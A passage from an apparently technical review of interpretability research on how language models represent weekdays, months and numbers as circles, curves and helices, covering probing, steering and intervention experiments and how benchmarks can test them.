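Here $v$ sets the band's direction and $c$ its position. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a point lies in the band if its distance from the centre line is less than a tenth of the typical distance. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the best band contained 64% of the points of a likely mixture, but only 18% of those of an irreducible feature. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

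Both indices measure how activations are distributed across a body of text, not how the model uses them, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. In an appendix, they consider an alternative definition based on interventions, in which a subspace represents the answer to a set of prompts if replacing its component of the activation with that from a source prompt always makes the model give the source prompt's answer. The whole activation trivially qualifies, so they require the smallest subspace that does. This is close to the objective of DAS without a penalty for changing other attributes. They did not use the intervention-based definition as their main one because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search without one.

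### Finding the circles

Their search relied on a side effect of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which penalises every dictionary vector used on an input. If an SAE had only two vectors for a circular feature, it would need both on nearly every input. It does better with many vectors spread around the circle, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring vectors then point in similar directions, so a cluster of similar dictionary vectors may mark a feature with several dimensions. On artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, clustering the vectors recovered both circles.

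Engels and colleagues clustered the dictionary vectors by similarity, rebuilt each activation from one cluster alone, and examined the principal components of the result. In layer 7 of GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 vectors into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half by eye. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity that corresponded to the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

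Among the 1,000 clusters, the two indices ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another way of combining the indices, months fell to 105th. The indices can shorten a search, but here a person still recognised the circles by looking at plots.

For Mistral 7B, the group trained its own SAEs, each with 65,536 dictionary vectors. They clustered the vectors of the layer 8 SAE into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000 of them. Days and months turned up again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible, and could not say whether other such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the clustering. The method that produced the best-known circles has therefore found only a handful, all of them related to the calendar.

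### Changing the day inside a sum

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts. One set contains sums such as "Two days from Monday is", with every day and every duration from one to seven. The other contains similar sums for months, with durations from one to twelve. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit (the raw score a model gives each token) among the valid answers.

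| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, so GPT-2 cannot do the tasks, even though it represents both weekdays and months as circles. The two larger models can do them, but they fail when the same problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

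The intervention acts on the token that names the day or month. At each layer, the experimenters took the five leading principal components of that token's activations and fitted a linear probe from them to a circle, with Monday at one angle, Tuesday at the next, and so on. They then moved the activation within the probe's plane to the ideal point for a different day, and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all the prompts. Unlike an interchange intervention, this needs no source prompt, only the name of the new day. The baselines were exchanging only the five principal components, exchanging the whole activation, and replacing the whole activation with the average.

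In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, setting the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than replacing the five components. The result was clearest for weekdays. The effect fell around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues also tested the plane that their clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured success as the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so lower is better. In layer 8, a probe fitted directly to the activations scored −2.58, and a probe fitted within the SAE plane scored −2.01. On layer 6, without refitting, the direct probe left the two logits nearly equal, with a difference of 0.029, while the SAE plane probe still scored −2.32. The SAE plane therefore transferred better between layers, although the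 SAE was trained without the task's labels.

The comparison with the five principal components is weaker evidence for the circle than it looks. The probe's plane lies inside those five dimensions, so exchanging all five also exchanges the plane. The circular intervention's advantage must therefore come from either the ideal placement of the new point or the averaging, which removes any other trace of the original day. Because of the averaging, the experiment also has no equivalent of RAVEL's Iso score. It shows that the position in the plane is enough to determine which day the model uses, but not that one can change that position and leave the token's other information intact.

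In a further test, they moved the activation to points all over the plane, out to twice the circle's radius. From the results in layer 5 of Mistral, they concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. (They also presented the circle as continuous, which Gupta and colleagues later disputed.)

The answer to the sum was harder to find. At the last token, where the model produces it, the leading principal components show no obvious circle. Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract whatever the starting day alone or the duration alone could explain. In layer 25 of Mistral, what remained formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model might use a "clock" algorithm, or a variant called "pizza", both known from small networks trained only on modular addition. A clock algorithm turns the two inputs into angles and adds them with identities such as

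$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b.$$

On this account, a model would compute "two days after Monday" by rotating the weekday circle. This was proposed as a possibility and not tested with an intervention.

### Llama adds first and converts afterwards

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts are questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The offsets run up to two full cycles. A fourth task is ordinary addition of numbers up to 100.

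They trained DAS at the last token to find three variables: the starting value, the offset and the result. In all four tasks, the switch from inputs to result happens at the MLP in layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for the two inputs just before that MLP and for the result just after it. The subspaces have 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks.

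| Task | Starting value | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 points, which suggests that the model has combined the month with the offset by then. Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle with the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. They found it across many layers at the token naming the day or month. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25, although DAS had located the result at layer 18. If the model computed the answer by rotating the weekday circle, the circle should be present when the rotation happens.

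The strongest evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. The numbers 2 and 14 share a position on a twelve-position clock but are distinct in ordinary addition. To test which applies, Feucht and colleagues took the activation from "six months after August" (8 + 6, counting January as 1) and inserted it into an unrelated addition prompt, swapping only the subspaces that DAS had found for the two results. The model tended to output 14. Across all the months prompts, it output the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and it never output the name of a month. When the answer to the months prompt was March, the model output 3 or 15, depending on whether the sum had passed December.

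Even when the model had answered a months question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the exchange produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. In the reverse exchange, inserting the result of "6+8=" into a months prompt made the model answer "February". This exchange was about as accurate as the model normally is on months, and its accuracy was at least 40% on all three calendar and clock tasks.

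The model does use circles for this addition, but their periods come from the decimal system. Earlier work had found that language models represent a number $n$ on several circles at once, with periods $T$ such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On each circle, $n$ is at an angle of $360°\times n/T$. The number 14, for example, is at 144° on the circle of period 10, at 288° on the circle of period 5, and at 0° on the circle of period 2, like every even number. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition alone, and in layer 18 the same probes also detected circles of period 2, 5 and 10 in the calendar tasks.

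Setting the angles to those of another number moved the average answer to the corresponding month, day or hour. But the experimenters had to enlarge the radius tenfold for this, and the effect varied between prompts. The intervention worked for most targets with "Seven months after January" and largely failed with "Three months after January". The experimenters therefore suggest that these circles may not fully determine what later layers do.

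They also found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP (about 0.2% of its neurons) that write mainly into the subspace that holds the sum. Each fires periodically as the sum grows and writes to the circle with the same period. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, from 81% to 37% on months (with offsets up to twelve), and from 92% to 41% on weekdays (with offsets up to seven). Zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%, 78% and 90%. Without the 28 neurons, the model still did better than chance (8% for months and 14% for weekdays), so it may have other ways to reach the answer.

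The results are least consistent for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues exchanged activations between weekdays and addition, the results made sense only if Monday counted as 5. When they moved the angles directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. The evidence that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays is good, but the evidence about which numbers it adds is much weaker for weekdays than for months.

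### Whether the two papers conflict

The two groups mostly measured different steps. Both found a circle at the token that names the day, and that the model passes the day on to the last token at around layers 15 to 18. Engels and colleagues intervened before that point. Moving August to October's place on the circle changes which month the model passes on, and the result would be the same whether the model then looks up "10" and adds six or rotates a circle. Their main experiment therefore supports the claim that the model reads the day from the plane, but it cannot show how the model uses the day afterwards.

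The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the answer also fits the later account. It was clear in layer 25 of Mistral, and Feucht and colleagues see one in layers 22 to 25 of Llama, several layers after the addition. Llama therefore probably converts the finished sum into a circle. This could also explain why Engels and colleagues placed the computation of the month in Llama 3 8B at around layers 20 to 25 and not at layer 18. They were looking for functions of the final month, which would miss a sum still stored as 14 and not yet converted to February.

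The conflict is over interpretation. Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks and suggested a clock algorithm. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exchanges between tasks are strong evidence against this algorithm, because rotating the month circle would have lost the difference between 3 and 15, which differ by one full turn.

The question is open for the other models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and they caution against assuming that their findings hold for other models. Llama 3 8B is closely related but not the same model, and much of the original evidence comes from Mistral, which they did not test. The models in both papers are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

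One piece of Feucht and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the rest. Llama-3.1-8B answered every months question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, but only 55% when it passed December. A circle has no first month, so a rotation should be equally easy everywhere. But on the prompts of Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B made only one mistake in the 78 months questions that pass December. With the same range of offsets, Llama-3.1-8B got about two thirds of such questions right on Feucht and colleagues' prompts. Errors on these questions therefore depend on the prompt or the version of the model. The absence of errors does not show that a model rotates, since it could also add and then convert the sum to a month correctly.

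Neither paper explains how the later layers turn 14 into February. The circle of months reappears in those layers, so the model could still use it for this conversion. Feucht and colleagues also tested only forward addition, so the model might answer questions like "what month is four months before July?" in a different way.

### Circles from word statistics

One explanation for the month circle is how often words appear near each other. January appears near February more often than near August, and near December about as often as near February. This pattern could produce the circle even if Llama does not add by rotating it and GPT-2 cannot do the sums at all.

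Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turn this into a derivation. They start from simple word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from pairs of words that occur close together. Earlier work had shown that these vectors follow the main eigenvectors of a matrix $M$, whose entry for two words measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that for two months this entry depends only on the gap between them, so that $M_{jk}=C(j-k)$, with the gap counted around the year. Then a wave with one cycle per year is an eigenvector:

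$$\sum_{k=0}^{11} C(j-k)\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}=\lambda_1\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}$$

The same equation holds for the sine, with the same $\lambda_1$. An embedding scales each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so month $j$ gets two coordinates proportional to

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\Big),$$

and the twelve months form a circle. Waves with two or more cycles per year are eigenvectors too. Their eigenvalues are smaller because co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the gap, so they add ripples in further dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to exchange a perfect circle, but a real loop of months may extend into a few more.

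The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Karkada and colleagues then set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which removed the statistics that seemed to produce the circle. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrence with other words also carries information about the season. For example, "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

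The proofs cover word embeddings, not language models, which also use context. For example, the other meaning of "May" displaces it in the word embeddings but not in Gemma, where the prompt makes clear that it is a month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from cycles to other kinds of symmetry. It recovers the month circle as one case and derives the circle of fifths from the symmetries of musical chords as another.

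*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats such shapes more generally, relating the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept's values. It also reports circles for concepts outside the calendar, including the hues of the colour wheel.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the month circle from an even simpler network. Its input records only which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, not their order or number, and it is trained to reproduce that list after compressing it through a smaller layer. With a layer of 1,000 numbers, its vectors for the months formed a circle. This arrangement saves space because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if their vectors overlap, the presence of one word helps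 the network reconstruct the other. In larger layers, where space was less scarce, the months moved towards separate, perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared. The network does no calendar arithmetic, so a circle of months can form without it.

Other circles do come from computation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, using data in which every pair of numbers occurs equally often. The network still formed circles, because it needs sines and cosines to calculate the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine coordinates, and to 3% when they removed only those.

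They propose to tell the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches which words occur together. For months in ordinary text it does, so word statistics are enough to explain the shape. But this check only tests where a circle came from. A model could acquire a circle from its training text and then learn to calculate with it, and only an intervention can show whether it did.

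### What an intervention has to distinguish

An experiment can show that a circle is part of a mechanism only if rotation and its rivals predict different outputs. They do when the result of a month calculation is inserted into an addition prompt. If the sum is 14, a rotation could pass on only the position in the year, 2, whereas ordinary addition would pass on 14. Swapping one month for another can't distinguish them, because every sensible algorithm gives the new month's answer.

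The same limit applies to the benchmarks. If MIB included the months task, with the answer month as the variable to locate, DAS would score about 85% just after layer 18, as it did for Feucht and colleagues. Those eight dimensions hold something closer to 14, but an entrant might conclude from the score that they hold "February". Interchange intervention accuracy cannot distinguish the two descriptions, whether the featurizer is linear or not, because they predict the same outputs within the months task.

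The calendar tasks also don't provide a case where a linear method misses a variable because of its shape. DAS found the inputs and the sum in Llama without assuming circles, and the presence of several decimal circles didn't prevent this. A featurizer designed to detect a circle of twelve months at the last token would have found little in layer 18.

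## Whether positions between the weekdays mean anything

A curve fitted through the points for the seven weekdays also passes through the points between them. A method that uses the whole curve assumes that these intermediate points are meaningful too, which Gupta and colleagues call the continuous manifold assumption. If it holds, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night, or for uncertainty between the two days. If it fails, the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring, and the points between them on the curve have no meaning.

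### Fitting a curve and steering along it

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) developed a steering method that follows such a curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, in layer 28 of 32. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, then fitted a curve to the activations for each task.

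1. They reduced each activation to its 64 leading principal components.
2. They averaged all the activations with the same correct answer, which gave one point per day.
3. They gave each average a position $u$ along the curve. For weekdays and months, this was its angle in the plane of the first two components. For letters and ages, it was the place in the sequence.
4. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve closes on itself.

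The result is a function $s$ that turns any position $u$ into an activation. Only the averages come from the model, and the spline fills in the rest. To steer from one average, $h_0$, to another, $h_1$, one can move in a straight line or along the curve:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two averages. On the idealised weekday circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. The midpoint along the circle is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

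To measure behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each day, with one further entry for all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability, so that the ordinary distance between two such lists (divided by $\sqrt{2}$) equals the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They then fitted a second spline, $\mathcal{M}_y$, through the average outputs for the seven days. If $\gamma(t)$ is the output at step $t$ of a steering path, the path's departure from this curve is

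$$E(\gamma)=\int_0^1 \min_{q\in\mathcal{M}_y}\Big[-\log\sum_i\sqrt{\gamma_i(t)\,q_i}\Big]\,dt.$$

The term in brackets is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Wurgaft and colleagues call a path with a low score "natural". The table gives these scores and the correlation between distances between activations and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line |
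|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. Along a straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve. The fit to that curve ($R^2$) was 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for the straight line. The fit was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

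The method also extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk over them. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Steering along one axis of this surface changed the model's position on the grid in that direction and barely changed its position in the other.

These results support using the curve to control outputs, but they are weaker evidence that the points between the averages mean anything to the model. The standard for a natural output is also a curve drawn between averages, so an even split between Monday and Tuesday counts as natural because it lies near that curve, whether or not any prompt leads the model to produce one. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, describes the model's weekday outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted through them.

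Steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how much of the activation was replaced rather than from the shape of the path.

### A path without labelled averages

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, reran the comparison with both paths restricted to the 64 components. On weekdays, the spline and the straight line then departed almost equally from natural outputs (0.1011 and 0.1014). But neither path steered the model well. A weekday was the most probable token at fewer than 5% of the points along them, and the target day ranked first at the end for only 29% of pairs. The rerun also used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. It therefore casts some doubt on the spline's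 advantage but does not show that the advantage came from the mismatch.

Oozeer and colleagues' own method needs neither class averages nor a known order of the values. They train a small encoder network to map activations into a space where the distance between two activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. They then look for the path between two activations that is shortest when measured in that space. The experimenter must supply the list of answer words, but does not have to label any prompts or decide in advance whether the concept is cyclic.

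On weekdays, this path departed from natural outputs by 0.0085, about a twelfth as much as the spline. Its departure was also lower on months, but higher than both alternatives on letters and ages. On all four tasks, it gave the target answer more probability than the other two methods. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces the whole activation while the other two change only 64 components, which partly explains its lead. They claim only that a smooth curve can usefully approximate a finite, clustered set of points, not that the activations truly form one.

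### A concept with values in between

Weekdays are an awkward test of continuity because there are only seven. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, which can take any value in a range. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the same distribution. Changing the mean from 300 to 700 moved the activations along one curve, and changing the standard deviation from 20 to 200 moved them along another.

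Real inputs can fill the gaps in these curves. For example, a list with a mean of 350 shows what lies between the activations for 300 and 400. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish nine means, spaced 50 apart, and it reached 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The probe has one direction for each mean, and they could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400, without training on 350. This would not generally work for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses. A probe that separated 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means further along the range, as expected if the curve bends.

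They also steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 shifted the mean of the output, but made its spread much larger than 100. Moving along a spline also shifted the mean, but kept the spread much closer to 100. A benchmark that listed mean and spread as separate attributes would count the wider spread as a failure of isolation.

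However, the spread of the model's output can also widen without intervention. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the mean of the output followed quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model therefore left the curve of constant spread as it moved from one mean to the other.

Mean and spread may also be hard to separate with a linear exchange. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and spread by adding a separate displacement for each, but the predictions did not match the actual average activations. The condition given earlier for isolating a variable requires the activation to be such a sum. They ran no interchange interventions on these activations, so how much a linear exchange of the mean would disturb the spread is unknown.

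Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar curve for a continuous quantity outside language. They trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and fitted a spline to its activations for the car's position. Steering along the spline produced frames of the car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous positions, followed by a jump to the end.

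The evidence for a continuous curve is much stronger for these quantities than for weekdays, because intermediate values occur in real inputs. But Sarfati and colleagues tested only numerical lists, and they point out that few concepts in natural language have such a clear scale.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline to weekdays, but steered the model much earlier. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation of the weekday token at layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop. They chose sentences that do not ask for a day because a question that does could itself force the output into seven steps. Day names took up 74% of the next-token probability in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but only 2% in these sentences.

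The edit is the one described earlier, except that they added a point on the spline, $s(u)$, in place of the target day's average.

When they moved $u$ around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, the change was much smoother. The contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew as the effect of the layer 2 intervention passed through more layers. They repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions, and the output again changed in steps at layer 2 and smoothly at layer 28.

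At layer 28, only a few layers remain before the output, so moving gradually from one day's average to the next produces a gradual shift in probability. The smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues therefore do not show that earlier layers represent anything between Monday and Tuesday. Sarfati and colleagues also steered at the last layer, so the real inputs along their continuous curve are better evidence for it than the steering results.

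Gupta and colleagues next measured how sensitive the model is to tiny changes at each point on and around the ring. They used the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in the layer-28 activation changes with each number in the layer-2 activation, and measured it on a grid covering the disc at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. Earlier work had found that activations from real inputs tend to sit where small changes have little effect. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, and each region of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like a spoke.

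The size of the effect varies widely with the model and the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model is at positions between days than at the days themselves.

| Model | Changes in all directions | Changes along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The evidence for separate states is therefore strong along the ring in the two larger models, modest in other directions, and weak in GPT-2 XL. The steps might come only from the vocabulary, which has seven names for days and none for anything in between. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday tokens from the output and recalculated the effect, it shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. They also appeared with random sets of tokens.

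*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the steps. It describes natural activations as lying in separate basins, and proposes that later layers push a slightly altered activation back into its basin. Steering would then work by moving the activation into a different basin. On this account, the model would treat a point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday as Monday.

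### Hours, uncertainty and ordinary text

The arcs between the weekdays could still hold some other information, despite the low sensitivity at the weekdays themselves. The best candidate was time of day, for which Engels and colleagues had reported evidence in 2024. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations at layer 30. Activations for the early phrases lay slightly towards the previous day, and those for the late phrases slightly towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

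Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times, in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." They found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation by similar amounts. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

They then checked whether the model uses the small shift inside the plane, using prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size had a similarly small effect. But a change of that size along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, moved the prediction 1.8 hours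 earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore has a usable representation of the hour that is almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, so a linear exchange can change the day without changing the hour.

Another possibility was that positions between two weekdays represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The smooth shift of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed would fit an arc that runs from "certainly Monday" to "certainly Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They read the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

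As the preference between two days became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring. Their average radius was 21 to 27% smaller with an even split than with full confidence in one day. Their angle relative to the nearest day hardly changed, so individual activations stayed near one day's spoke or the other's and the arc between them remained mostly empty. Averaging the two groups would have given a point between the days, which would have looked like evidence for a continuous ring. The pattern also held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, although the spokes of neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

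Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, up to 20, since larger numbers make the model less certain of the answer. The groups formed a stack of circles, like a curved cylinder. In both papers, uncertainty mainly changes something other than the angle. But in Gupta and colleagues' prompts the uncertainty is stated in the text, while in these questions it comes from the difficulty of the sum.

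Finally, Gupta and colleagues examined ordinary web text to check whether it filled the arcs with something nobody had thought to test. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, then used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and examined the rest. At first the arcs did not look empty, because activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

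To find the cause of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them towards one another.

This test cannot detect effects of words after the weekday, such as "night" in "Monday night", because the models process text from left to right, so later words cannot change the activation at the weekday. The shared shift also affects linear exchanges, because exchanging the weekday plane copies any part of the source sentence's shift that lies in that plane.

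Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circle as spurious, and they accept that its shape may reflect the statistics of the training text. They also note that researchers do not yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether such regions reliably mark natural activations. The sensitivity between days could partly depend on the spline they fitted. The weekday concept may also be especially likely to show separate states because it has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

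### What exchanges between real inputs can check

In RAVEL and MIB, the source activation always comes from a real prompt, so for a weekday it falls in one of seven clusters. If two featurizers assign the same coordinates to every activation in those clusters but fit different curves between them, every exchange gives the same result for both. They therefore get the same score, whether or not their curves between the clusters are right.

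A benchmark could not easily add the missing points between weekdays, because the causal model would have to supply the right answer, and no ordinary causal model of weekdays has a value halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The results of Gupta and colleagues do not suggest what the answer should be either. A low score on such a test might therefore show only that there was no right answer.

The test would make sense for a continuous quantity. With Sarfati and colleagues' lists, a benchmark could train a method on means of 300, 400, 600 and 700, then use it to set the mean to 500 without a source prompt. The output would be correct if it had a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. A method that had learned the right curve could pass. DAS as it stands could not do the task, because it finds a subspace but has no rule for which point in it represents 500.

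Existing benchmarks come closest to testing in-between positions with attributes that have many ordered values, such as latitude in RAVEL. A city held out from training can lie between two training cities, so a featurizer that has learned a curve has to place it correctly. But the source is a real city, and DAS can copy its coordinates without modelling the curve.

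## Numbers, counters and sequences: helices, curves and onion representations

Weekdays and months have few values and fit in a plane. Numbers, positions in a text and whole sequences have many more, and researchers have found more complicated shapes for them. As with the weekday circle, linear methods fail on these shapes only if every subspace that captures the variable also captures something else that the benchmark tests. Small subspaces seem to be enough to capture numbers and character counts, but some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear method can separate into elements.

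### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They first looked at how GPT-J's activations change as a number grows. Part of the activation repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of a number $a$:

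$$h(a)=C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

The matrix $C$ holds fitted weights, with one column for each entry of $B(a)$. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles while moving along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 together and called the result a generalised helix. They chose 100 partly because people count in tens.

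*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar patterns in six language models from three families. But according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), when a model learns addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether periodic structure emerges.

The formula has nine terms, but the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the curve fits within eight dimensions however much it twists. If the formula is right, exchanging the values along those dimensions replaces one number with another exactly, and DAS could do this without using the fact that the numbers form a helix.

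To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran prompts such as "23+5=" and replaced the activation of the first number with the helix's point for a different number, such as 61. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new answer, 66. For comparison, they instead inserted the real activation for 61, its first nine principal components, a fit with circles but no line, or a fit with powers of $a$ instead of waves. The table gives the best result at any layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

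| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Powers of $a$ | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $b$ to $a$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| Subtract 23 from $a$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Divide $a$ by 5, rounding down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| Multiply $a$ by 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
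| Solve $x-a=0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

The helix did well on addition and subtraction. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but stopped working when the experimenters fitted it to the numbers in a random order. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On three of the other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

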